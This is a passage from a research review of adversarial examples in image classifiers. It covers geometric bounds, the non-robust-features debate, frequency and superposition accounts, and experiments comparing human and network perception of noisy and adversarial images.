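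*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the result to any space with enough concentration. The paper defines α(b) as the largest probability that can lie farther than b from a set with probability at least one half. If a classifier's error rate exceeds α(b), more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error.

To prove this, suppose that at least half of the inputs were farther than b from every error. By the definition of α, all but a share α(b) of the space would lie within b of these safe inputs. The error set is bigger than α(b), so some error would have to lie within b of a safe input, which is a contradiction. More than half of the inputs therefore lie within b of an error, and a second step of length b′ extends this to all but a share α(b′) of the inputs, now within b + b′ of an error. For spheres and many similar spaces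 of fixed size, the necessary distance shrinks like 1/√d. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether natural images form such a space.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped the requirement that the classifier makes errors. They consider images in the unit cube, where every pixel value runs from 0 to 1, and a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. For a random image from that class, the chance that the classifier either mislabels it or changes its answer within an L2 distance ε is at least

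1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

U is the highest density of the class, on a scale where images spread evenly over the cube have a density of 1. (The published theorem mistakenly has 2π in the exponent, which later authors corrected from the proof.) With U = 1 and ε = 1, the chance is at least 99.3 per cent in any dimension, even though opposite corners of the cube are 28 apart for an MNIST digit and 388 apart for an ImageNet photograph.

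At ε = 1.76, the length from the 2013 digits, the bound becomes vacuous once U exceeds about 186,000. If each of a digit's 784 pixels avoided just 2 per cent of its range, the class would occupy at most 0.98⁷⁸⁴ of the cube, and U would be at least 7.6 million. Real digits, with their black borders and connected strokes, are far more restricted.

In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) replace the assumption of evenly spread images with a smooth generator that produces each image from a list of k random normal numbers. They assume that changing the list by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt. Applying the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to the lists, they show that if no class holds more than half of the images, at least 83 per cent of images have an adversarial example within 2L. With images scaled to a typical length of √k, this is a small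 change when k is large and L is not. More classes bring the boundary closer still. The argument also gives a reason why adversarial perturbations transfer between classifiers, since two classifiers that rarely disagree must share many of them.

The theorem's bound is loose for real networks. Using a generator trained on CIFAR-10 with k = 100, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that a quarter of images must have an adversarial example within 10 per cent of the image's length. The measured distance was about 0.02 per cent for two ordinary networks and 0.2 per cent for an adversarially trained one. The theorem allows a classifier to be hundreds of times more robust than the ordinary networks, so it cannot be the main reason for their weakness.

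Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap on MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical error set, a half-space whose boundary cut across the direction in which digits vary most. It contained 1 per cent of the digits, but the average distance from a digit to the set was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network that misclassified 0.7 per cent of digits, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. Another half-space, cut across a direction in which digits hardly vary, contained only 0.01 per cent of the digits but was 0.084 away on average, much as Tanay and Griffin's account of tilted boundaries would predict. A low error rate on clean digits therefore does not determine how close the errors are.

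### Real images fill very little space

People easily recognise slightly altered images, which suggests that robust classification of natural images is possible. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that, for images scaled to a length of at most 1, a classifier can withstand perturbations of length ε only if nearly all of at least one class fits into a volume of at most a constant times exp(−dε). For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the exponential is about 10⁻¹³³. The bound is so small because a high-dimensional region loses almost all of its volume when a thin layer near its surface is removed, and the robustly classified images must fit in what remains.

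Confining each class to a tiny volume does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes might occupy the same volume. A robust classifier exists if the classes are also well separated. Pal and colleagues give an example on a sphere of radius 1, where one class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point and the other covers the rest evenly. The density of the small class has no upper limit at its centre, so Shafahi and colleagues' bound gives no information here. A flat boundary around the patch still works well. Distances from the centre are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, so a perturbation of 0.01 can carry only about a tenth of the small class across the boundary, however high the dimension.

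This does not contradict the 2018 theorems, which apply to classes that are spread out. Shafahi and colleagues themselves argued that the data matter more than the dimension. They considered "big MNIST", in which each pixel becomes a block of b by b identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable distance grows by exactly a factor of b. The per-pixel size of the perturbation stays the same, as it did when Tanay and Griffin enlarged their digits. CIFAR-10 images were far easier to attack than MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, although both have about 3,100 dimensions.

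*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) measures how much space real classes fill as resolution rises. It uses photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures classed by generator. Each class's images were enclosed in a box aligned with the directions in which they vary, and the box's volume was expressed as exp(−λd). For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. At 32 by 32, a box with λ = 0.80 already fills only about 1 part in 10¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube.

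These are rough estimates. The boxes required more images than dimensions, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues generated at least 30,000 altered copies per class by rotating, cropping and filtering the originals. Even so, the bound for the cube would be useful only if the estimates were wrong by an enormous factor. With λ = 0.80, it gives no guarantee for perturbations smaller than about 0.5 per pixel, half the range from black to white.

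Higher resolution nevertheless made the networks easier to fool, at least per pixel. The study trained 192 networks, combining four designs, four training or defence methods and four resolutions for each set of pictures. As resolution rose from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, the mean squared pixel change that was enough to fool the most robust network at each resolution on 90 per cent of images fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the generated pictures.

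The same results look different in L2 length, because the larger images have 39 times as many pixel values. The length grew by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.7 across the three sets, and for food it rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. Enlarging the pixels, as in big MNIST, would have raised the best achievable length by a factor of 6.25, while the theoretical limit for classes spread evenly over the cube would not have risen. Real pictures fall between these cases, perhaps because higher resolution adds fine detail that networks use and attackers can alter. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the images or the networks.

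## Predictive patterns that people cannot read

The geometric results compare the lengths of adversarial perturbations and random noise, but they don't explain what the harmful directions contain. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these directions contain real evidence about the label. In their account, photographs contain faint patterns that go with particular classes, and networks learn to use these patterns because they help predict the label. An attacker changes the network's answer by replacing one class's pattern with another's.

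### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and f averages zero over all images. Two quantities then describe the feature:

usefulness = average of y·f(x)

robust usefulness = average of the lowest y·f(x + r) that any allowed perturbation r can produce

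A feature is useful but non-robust if it clearly correlates with the correct label on unmodified images, but small perturbations can make it point to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only the correlation on unmodified images, so a network may come to rely on any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.

An invented example shows how a pattern can be invisible, reliable and fragile at once. The images have 3,072 pixel values, as in CIFAR-10, each varying independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. A fixed, random-looking pattern shifts every value up or down by 0.01 in one class, and the shifts are reversed in the other. A person sees only static, and guessing the class from a single pixel value is right just 54 per cent of the time. But a linear classifier that adds or subtracts each value according to the pattern makes fewer than one error in 50 million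 images.

An attacker can typically cross this classifier's boundary by moving each value by only 0.01, a change with an L2 length of about 0.55. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 is ten times as long but causes only about 4 errors in 100,000. The boundary is close because the classes are close together in the direction that best separates them. That direction separates new images as well as it separates the training images, so overfitting, which Tanay and Griffin blamed for nearby boundaries, does not explain this one.

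### Training on images that look mislabelled

The main experiment tests whether real adversarial perturbations contain patterns of this kind. It has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image and use PGD to perturb the image until the network assigns it to that class.
3. Relabel the image as the target class. A picture of a dog might now have the label "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
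4. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone.
5. Test the new network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. They limited the L2 length of the perturbations to 0.5 and 3 respectively, a per-pixel size below 0.01 in both cases. In one version they chose the targets at random, so the visible object was unrelated to the new label. In the other, the target was always the next class on the list, so the visible object predicted the new label perfectly, but a network that relied on it would misclassify ordinary images.

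| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correctly labelled | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Every label in the fixed-target training set was wrong, yet the network trained on it classified 43.7 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. It gave the shifted label to only 16.2 per cent, so it had relied more on the perturbations than on the visible objects.

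The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because dogs account for 118 of the 203 original classes. A classifier that always predicted "dog" could score about 58 per cent. However, a network would not learn to do this from the altered labels, because they do not favour "dog".

As a control, Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations from an adversarially trained network instead. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell to 25.2 per cent for random targets and 5.8 per cent for fixed ones. The perturbations therefore must come from a network that relies on fragile patterns.

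They also tried removing such patterns from the training data. They rebuilt each CIFAR-10 training image by starting from an unrelated picture and adjusting it until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the original. A network trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt images was 48.2 per cent accurate under attacks of L2 length 0.25. Accuracy under the same attacks was 4.5 per cent after ordinary training on the original images and 82.5 per cent after adversarial training. Changing only the training images can therefore make a network more robust, though much less so than adversarial training.

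### Why random noise could not give this result

If the second step added random noise instead, random targets would leave both the image and the noise unrelated to the new label. The new network could only memorise its training set and would score about 10 per cent on ordinary images. With fixed targets, only the visible object would predict the new label, so the network would learn the shifted labels and score close to zero on ordinary images.

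Adding a fixed random pattern for each class would not work either. The network could easily learn that a certain pattern means "horse", but ordinary photographs of horses do not contain that pattern. The experiment can succeed only if the perturbation is correlated with the assigned label and with the same class in ordinary photographs.

*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team's reply to critics, similarly argues that a network trained on adversarial perturbations would do badly on the test set if those perturbations exploited only directions that are useless for classifying new images.

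The reply also answers Eric Wallace's suggestion that the new network might just be copying the old one. It cannot be copying the weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs. If it is copying the features, it is doing what Ilyas and colleagues claim. The reply adds that other researchers had failed to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its outputs on random Gaussian inputs.

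### Perturbations that teach a new network nothing

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of several critical comments that *Distill* published with the reply, raises the concern that the perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features. Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. It scored 23.5 per cent on ordinary CIFAR-10 images after training on the random-target set, well above chance, but only 6.8 per cent after training on the fixed-target set. The fixed-target result is therefore the better evidence, even though its accuracy is lower.

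Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial perturbations contain no pattern that a new network can use. He trained ten more networks of the same design as the one under attack, then searched for perturbations that minimised

loss of the attacked network for the target label + average loss of the ten others for the true label

The second term penalises any change that would also mislead the other networks, which should remove patterns they share. The resulting perturbations fooled the attacked network 99.3 per cent of the time but produced the target label in a newly trained network only 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for plain PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with them:

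| Source of the perturbations | L2 limit | Accuracy on correct labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, ordinary network | 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, adversarially trained network | 0.5 | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Nakkiran, plain PGD | 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, modified attack | 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

When trained on images from the modified attack, the new network learned to classify by the visible object, as it would have with random noise. Perturbations can therefore be adversarial without containing anything useful about the target class.

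Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns to learn, in which a network must tell nearly black images from nearly white ones. He added slight pixel noise and gave 10 per cent of the 10,000 training images the wrong label. With black at −1 and white at +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was still robust after one pass through the training data, but once it had been trained until it fitted the wrong labels too, changes of 0.01 per pixel were enough to change its answer on almost every test image.

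In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues agree that such "bugs" exist and say they never claimed otherwise. They claim that fixing the bugs will not be enough because standard attacks also exploit useful patterns, and this claim holds up. They also argue that the useful pattern is not a minor by-product of PGD, because the fixed-target network relied more on the perturbation than on the visible object. This argument is weaker. When Nakkiran ran plain PGD with a limit on maximum pixel change, the network relied more on the object, with 23.7 per cent accuracy on correct labels and 40.4 per cent on shifted ones.

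*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) measures how common the two kinds are. It compares the average output of four networks of the same design with and without each perturbation. A large difference suggests that the perturbation uses a pattern the networks share, and almost no difference suggests a bug. On CIFAR-10, many of the successful small perturbations exploited bugs, while larger ones mostly used shared patterns. If this test is reliable, the distance from an image to the decision boundary may often depend on a quirk of one network.

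Crawford and colleagues also flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the perturbed images slightly. Images made with plain PGD kept their target label 95 per cent of the time, but about 86 per cent of those made with Nakkiran's method went back to the correct label. Nakkiran's bugs are closer to the pockets that Szegedy and colleagues imagined, since a small, undirected change usually undoes them.

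### Separating perturbations with a linear classifier

A single adversarial perturbation looks like static, but many together have a simple structure. In *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) computed one-step perturbations for many images and labelled each with the class of its original image. A linear classifier could then separate the classes using only the perturbations.

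They proved this for a two-layer ReLU network with random weights. A one-step perturbation is the gradient times a number whose sign depends on the label. The gradient at an image is a weighted sum of the weight vectors of the units active there, about half of the total. Let v be the same sum over all the units. Every gradient contains about half the terms of v, so it lies at roughly 45 degrees to v. Perturbations for one class are therefore roughly 45 degrees from v and those for the other class roughly 45 degrees from −v, so a flat boundary separates them. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions is typically about 89 degrees from the nearer of v and −v.

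The proof also covers lazy training, in which the weights barely move. For a ResNet-18 trained in small steps on CIFAR-10, a linear classifier fitted the perturbations almost perfectly throughout training, and it also worked on perturbations of test images. With steps 100 times as large, it separated the perturbations less cleanly, but they were still easier to classify than the photographs.

This explains only half of the relabelling experiment, which Zhang and colleagues use it to explain. An untrained network contains no information about photographs, so the class information in its perturbations comes entirely from the labels used to compute them. That makes the perturbations easy to learn from, but the learned pattern is useful on ordinary photographs only if the attacked network has found patterns that real images contain.

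### Where the energy lies

Adversarial perturbations might differ from random noise in how fine-grained they are. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, where low frequencies capture broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies capture fine detail. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) measured how much of each type of disturbance falls at each frequency.

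| Image or disturbance | Distribution over frequencies |
|---|---|
| Natural images | Mostly low |
| Gaussian noise | Even |
| PGD perturbations of an ordinary network | Roughly even |
| PGD perturbations of an adversarially trained network | Mostly low |

An adversarial perturbation for an ordinary network differs little from Gaussian noise in frequency content. Both have far more fine detail than a photograph, which helps explain why both look like static. Their different effects must come from how the waves are arranged relative to the patterns the network uses.

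Yin and colleagues also showed that fine detail contains a lot of information about the label. They kept only the highest frequencies of ImageNet photographs, which left images that looked almost blank until amplified. Networks trained and tested on these images still exceeded 50 per cent accuracy.

However, filtering out fine detail does not make a network safe. The ordinary network was sensitive to added waves at all but the lowest frequencies, so an attacker could also cause errors with broader patterns. This is one reason JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, failed as a defence. Regular patterns can do great damage even without a gradient calculation. Some single waves with a per-pixel size of about 0.11 cut ImageNet accuracy below 10 per cent while leaving the objects recognisable.

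### How general are these patterns?

Non-robust features also occur in medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images and got above-chance accuracy on all of them. Balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, was 59.2 per cent for tissue slides, compared with 11 per cent for guessing, and 81.6 per cent for detecting pneumonia, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. However, they used random targets, so Goh's concern about traces of robust features applies to these results.

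The patterns were much less useful once the images changed. On clean images of tissue slides, an ordinary network was 88.6 per cent accurate and an adversarially trained one 76.1 per cent. After blurring, added noise, compression and similar changes, the ordinary network's average accuracy fell to 24.9 per cent and the adversarially trained network's to 45.8 per cent.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether these patterns should count as features. They found the patterns of little use to three methods that learn from unlabeled images, including diffusion models, which learn to generate pictures, and regard them as shortcuts that only suit training with labels. The patterns can also mislead classifiers without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which adversarially trained networks outperform ordinary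 ones, and attributes this to misleading non-robust features.

### Interference between features

Another explanation is that the fragility comes from superposition, in which the features a network stores overlap. Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that the resulting interference is usually small but can become large when someone coordinates it.

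The arithmetic resembles that of the linear explanation. Suppose 99 other features each overlap a target feature by 0.2, and each changes by 0.05. If the changes have random signs, their combined effect on the target is typically about 0.1. If an attacker chooses the signs so that all the effects add up, the total is 0.99. Such a perturbation slightly changes many unrelated features, which would explain why it looks like noise to a person. Gorton and Lewis also suggest that a new network can learn from relabelled images because the perturbations activate combinations of features that are useful on real images.

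In experiments on small artificial networks, more overlap generally made a network easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. The evidence from a ResNet-18 is indirect because its overlap could not be measured directly or changed.

When Stevinson and colleagues gave an artificial network as many dimensions as classes, its features did not overlap and 1,000 attacks found no adversarial examples. They also trained vision transformers, which are image classifiers, with a narrow layer just before the output. A perturbation that changed the classification from truck to car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from how the classes overlapped. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in the other classes' scores was 0.89 when that layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten.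 Attacks still succeeded on networks with the wider layer, so overlap between classes in that layer cannot fully explain adversarial examples.

The two accounts disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues say a feature is fragile because a small change to the image can reverse it. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two ideas in an artificial network whose non-robust features the researchers had chosen in advance. Adversarial training removed exactly those features, which were the ones that added to interference on balance. It is still unknown whether this happens in networks trained on photographs.

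### Unreadable but informative

An adversarial perturbation can be informative in the same way as the invented pattern of 0.01 shifts. A person can't recognise any shape in it, but a network can learn the pattern from many labelled images. A random perturbation may look much the same, but its values have no consistent relation to any class. Perturbations like Nakkiran's affect one network's answer, but, as with random ones, a new network can't learn anything about the target class from them.

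Nakkiran points out that a training set could mislead a network even if a person checking it would find every label correct. Suppose someone perturbs every CIFAR-10 training image towards the next class, within an L2 length of 0.5, but keeps the correct labels. The patterns for each class then appear under the label of the class before it. By symmetry with the relabelling experiment, a network trained on these images should assign ordinary test images to the class before their true one about 43.7 per cent of the time.

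## What people can read in noisy and adversarial images

The 2013 claim is partly about people, but Szegedy and colleagues did not test how well anyone could read their noisy or adversarial digits. Later experiments mostly used photographs, and few showed people both noisy and adversarial images.

In *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019) showed both noisy and adversarial images to fourteen people in a brain scanner. They used 48 pictures, half of them human or animal faces and half objects. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, and participants pressed a button if it belonged to the same broad group, animate or inanimate, as the one before. Every picture had a clean version, a version with Gaussian noise and two adversarial versions, one made with PGD and the other with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which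 also searches by gradient. Both attacks made the network VGG-19 label every picture "gibbon".

| Version of the picture | Accuracy of people | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97.5% | 0.664 seconds |
| Adversarial, PGD | 97.7% | 0.679 seconds |
| Adversarial, Carlini–Wagner | 96.6% | 0.661 seconds |
| Gaussian noise | 99.2% | 0.674 seconds |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The result supports the claim that adversarial images stay readable, but the noisy images were just as easy to read, so the study did not reproduce the 2013 finding that noisy images are harder for people.

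The noise was probably far too mild to do so. Both attacks could change a pixel value by at most 48 of 255 brightness levels, or 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Han and colleagues adjusted the noise by eye until it looked about as strong as the attacks, and they report a standard deviation (σ) of 0.5 without giving the scale. Noise with a σ of 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1 would look much stronger than the attacks, so the figure more likely refers to the rescaled pixel values that standard ImageNet networks take as input. That corresponds to a σ of about 0.11 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 1 for the noise on the 2013 digits.

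The PGD pictures also contained a good deal of random noise. According to the paper, the attack first changed every pixel value randomly by up to 48 levels, then took at most 20 steps of one level each. The initial random change has a per-pixel size of about 0.11.

Photographs also survive noise better than small digits do, because a viewer can average over more neighbouring pixels without losing the object. Averaging over n pixels divides the standard deviation σ of independent noise by √n. A face in a picture 224 pixels across is usually still recognisable after averaging over blocks of 10 by 10, which would reduce σ from 0.11 to 0.011. The strokes of an MNIST digit are only two or three pixels wide, so averaging over blocks much larger than 3 by 3 would blur them away. Blocks of 3 by 3 reduce σ only from 1 to 0.33.

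*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) describes a preliminary experiment in which 349 people looked at original and adversarially altered MNIST digits. Most of the altered digits remained recognisable. The attack made large changes to at most 112 pixels, or 14.29 per cent of the image.

### People and networks in heavy noise

People identified photographs better than ordinary networks did when noise was heavy enough to cause errors. In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) asked 15 people to identify ten breeds of dog under Gaussian noise with a σ between 40 and 200 brightness levels (0.16 to 0.78 on a 0-to-1 scale). They chose this range because people were still accurate at a σ of 100 in early trials. Three networks that matched people on clean pictures did much worse than people on noisy ones. Further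 training on noisy pictures narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Participants in that study could look for as long as they liked. Dodge and Karam limited viewing to 100 milliseconds, too short for an eye movement, in a second experiment, *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), which used animals that are easy to tell apart. People still did far better than networks trained on clean pictures. Networks trained on noisy pictures came close to people at most noise levels but fell behind at the highest.

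The scoring in both experiments may have favoured people slightly. Each picture appeared first in its noisiest version, and a correct answer also counted for all the milder versions. Someone who guessed at random among ten breeds at every showing would score 10 per cent at the highest noise level but 41 per cent at the lowest, after five guesses. A network that gives the same answer every time would score 10 per cent at every level, and networks without noise training tended to favour one or two breeds in heavy noise. The comparison at the highest level is unaffected, because there were no earlier guesses to count.

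*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) reports 82,880 laboratory responses from people shown pictures with twelve kinds of distortion. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. The noise test used grey pictures with contrast cut to 30 per cent, and changed each pixel by a random amount drawn uniformly from a fixed range. A later review, *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), reports that at a noise level where people were still 50 to 60 per cent correct, all the tested networks were essentially at chance, which is 6.25 per cent. In strong noise, one of the networks, ResNet-152, classified nearly every picture as a bottle.

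When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on pictures with this noise, the result reversed, and the network beat people by a wide margin.

| Study | Task and viewing time | Networks trained on the same noise |
|---|---|---|
| Dodge and Karam, dogs | 10 breeds, no time limit | Well behind people |
| Dodge and Karam, easy animals | 8 categories, 100 milliseconds | Close to people except in the heaviest noise |
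| Geirhos and colleagues | 16 categories, 200 milliseconds | Well ahead of people |

The amount of training may explain much of the disagreement. Dodge and Karam had 250 training photographs of dogs and 200 of the other animals, whereas Geirhos and colleagues used about a fifth of ImageNet. However, the networks Geirhos and colleagues trained on every distortion except uniform noise, or except salt-and-pepper noise (which turns random pixels black or white), scored only 11 to 14 per cent on the one left out. A network trained on the omitted noise itself scored above 70 per cent. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people, and the people tested had not practised on either.

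More recent networks have caught up with people on other distortions. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 vision models and 19 people on six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from small tiles of other pictures, covering it with geometric shapes or cutting it into bent vertical lines. The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, but people did better on the strongest version of the vertical lines. The models made different mistakes from people, so equal accuracy did not mean that they relied on the same parts of the picture.

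Li and colleagues left out Gaussian noise because models trained on images from the web have probably seen noisy pictures, so their results do not show how current models compare with people in heavy noise. The results do show that the gaps between people and models found in 2017 and 2018 are a poor guide to current models.

### Digits that networks read and people hardly can

The 2013 figure, in which a simple classifier read 51 per cent of the digits that people supposedly could hardly read, seems to conflict with these findings but may not. "Hardly readable" describes an impression, whereas the classifier was scored on answers it had to give for every digit. People who have to choose can often do well on pictures they would call unreadable, so the figure does not establish that the classifier did better than people.

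The task also suits a simple classifier. MNIST digits are centred and of similar size, so a given pixel provides similar evidence in every image. Suppose there are only two possible images, which differ in 40 pixels that are black in one and white in the other. Under noise with σ = 1, a guess based on any one of those pixels is wrong 31 per cent of the time, while a classifier that adds up the evidence from all 40 is wrong only about once in 1,300 images. Real tasks are harder than this, because handwriting comes in many styles and a photograph can show an object in any position.

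Training on noisy images could also give a network an advantage over people, as it did in experiments by Geirhos and colleagues. The 2013 paper does not describe any such training for its digit classifiers, so the simplicity of the task is a better explanation for their 51 per cent accuracy.

An attacker can also build images that a network labels confidently but people cannot read. In *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2018) started from the average of all ImageNet pictures and adjusted it until AlexNet assigned it to a chosen class with 99 per cent confidence. People saw meaningless noise in these images, but they easily recognised photographs that the researchers had altered slightly to make AlexNet equally confident of a wrong class. Only three people took part, one of them an author, and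 the study had no Gaussian noise condition.

People may be able to guess a machine's label for an adversarial image even if they see no object in it. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), participants agreed reliably with the machine's labels for several kinds of image, including some resembling television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of that agreement to the choice of images and answer options. A person might, for instance, rule out options by colour. Agreement fell to near chance when the experiments controlled for these factors.

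In July 2026, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) still described its central assumption as untested. The assumption is that people's accuracy falls faster than a model's as a certain kind of perturbation grows. The paper proposes an experiment with a "cannot tell" option and a Gaussian noise condition with the same L2 length as the perturbation, but the figures it gives are placeholders for human responses. A similar experiment on MNIST digits at σ = 1 would directly test the part of the 2013 claim about people.

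### When people notice a perturbation

An image can be readable and still look altered. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been perturbed. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions, one clean and four with adversarial perturbations of increasing maximum pixel change.

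| Maximum pixel change | L2 length if every value changes by the maximum | Noticed by people |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1.5 | Almost never |
| 4/255 | 6.1 | Most of the time |
| 8/255 | 12.2 | More than 80% of the time |

At 1/255, attacks had already reduced the accuracy of two ordinarily trained networks from 73.7 and 76.9 per cent to 0.15 and 0.05 per cent. At some sizes, then, a perturbation defeats an unprotected network almost every time and people rarely see it. People would probably notice perturbations less often in everyday life than in the survey, where participants had seen examples and were looking for them. The survey had no random noise condition, so we can't tell from it whether people notice adversarial perturbations more or less easily than noise of the same size.

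People may also classify an adversarial image correctly simply because they can't see the perturbation. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* points out that people may miss tiny changes because of limits on the sharpness of their eyesight and their sensitivity to contrast. The perturbation would then never reach the parts of the brain that recognise objects, so people's success would reveal little about how robust those parts are. A fair test needs perturbations that the eye can detect.

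### When a perturbation changes the answer

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) designed such a test in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They computed perturbations against ten networks at once, because perturbations that fool many networks are more likely to fool another. They gave each network an initial layer that blurs the image away from its centre, roughly as the eye does. The maximum change was 32 brightness levels (0.125), which was large enough for participants to see.

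Thirty-eight people viewed pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds each. A series of black-and-white patterns followed each picture to cut short further processing, and the participant chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Brief viewing causes some mistakes even on clean pictures, which makes small effects easier to detect. It also gives the brain less time to use feedback from later stages of visual processing, a mechanism the networks lack.

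For comparison, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same picture. Flipping it keeps its size and most of its visual texture but destroys its match with the picture. If people made more mistakes only because the perturbation degraded the picture, the original and flipped versions should cause about the same number of mistakes.

People classified pictures less accurately with the original perturbation than with the flipped one. The difference was clear for cats and dogs and for broccoli and cabbage, but less clear for spiders and snakes. On cats and dogs, 22 of 35 participants did worse with the original perturbation. The drop in accuracy relative to clean pictures was about 10 per cent, according to *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*.

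In another part of the experiment, neither of the answers offered was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane, perturbed towards "dog", and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups of classes, they chose the class targeted by the perturbation more than half the time. Loss of image quality cannot explain this, because it would not favour either answer. The effect was significant among quick responses but not among the slowest third.

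This is the closest human counterpart to the comparison between adversarial perturbations and random noise, and it suggests that the direction of a perturbation matters to people too. The effect on networks was much larger. The original perturbations fooled two networks not used to design them between 57 and 89 per cent of the time, while the flipped ones changed those networks' answers on fewer than 1.5 per cent of pictures.

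The perturbations were not small by the standards of neural network research. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, put their L2 length at 48.7 and note that above about 20 an attacker could fool people just by pasting in an object of the target class. Elsayed and colleagues had already answered part of this objection by reporting that people with unlimited time generally still recognised the original object. They also noted that the perturbations often broke up the edges of objects or changed textures, which would affect viewers more when they had little time to look.

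Five years later, a follow-up, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2023), again reports an influence on people. It shares several authors with the first study, so it is not an independent replication.

### Neurons in a monkey's visual cortex

Guo and colleagues looked for the same asymmetry in a monkey's brain. They recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that is important for recognising objects. Nobody can calculate a gradient through a brain, so they used an artificial network to predict each site's response, computed perturbations against the network and showed the monkey the perturbed pictures. Each day's recordings improved the next day's predictions. After six days, perturbations with an L2 length of 1 changed the responses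 2.7 times as much as on the second day.

The computed perturbations changed responses much more than Gaussian noise of the same length did. Guo and colleagues used the root mean square change in response for the noise and the average change for the attacks. The root mean square is never smaller than the average, so the comparison slightly favours the noise. An attack based on a better model of the brain could only make the difference larger.

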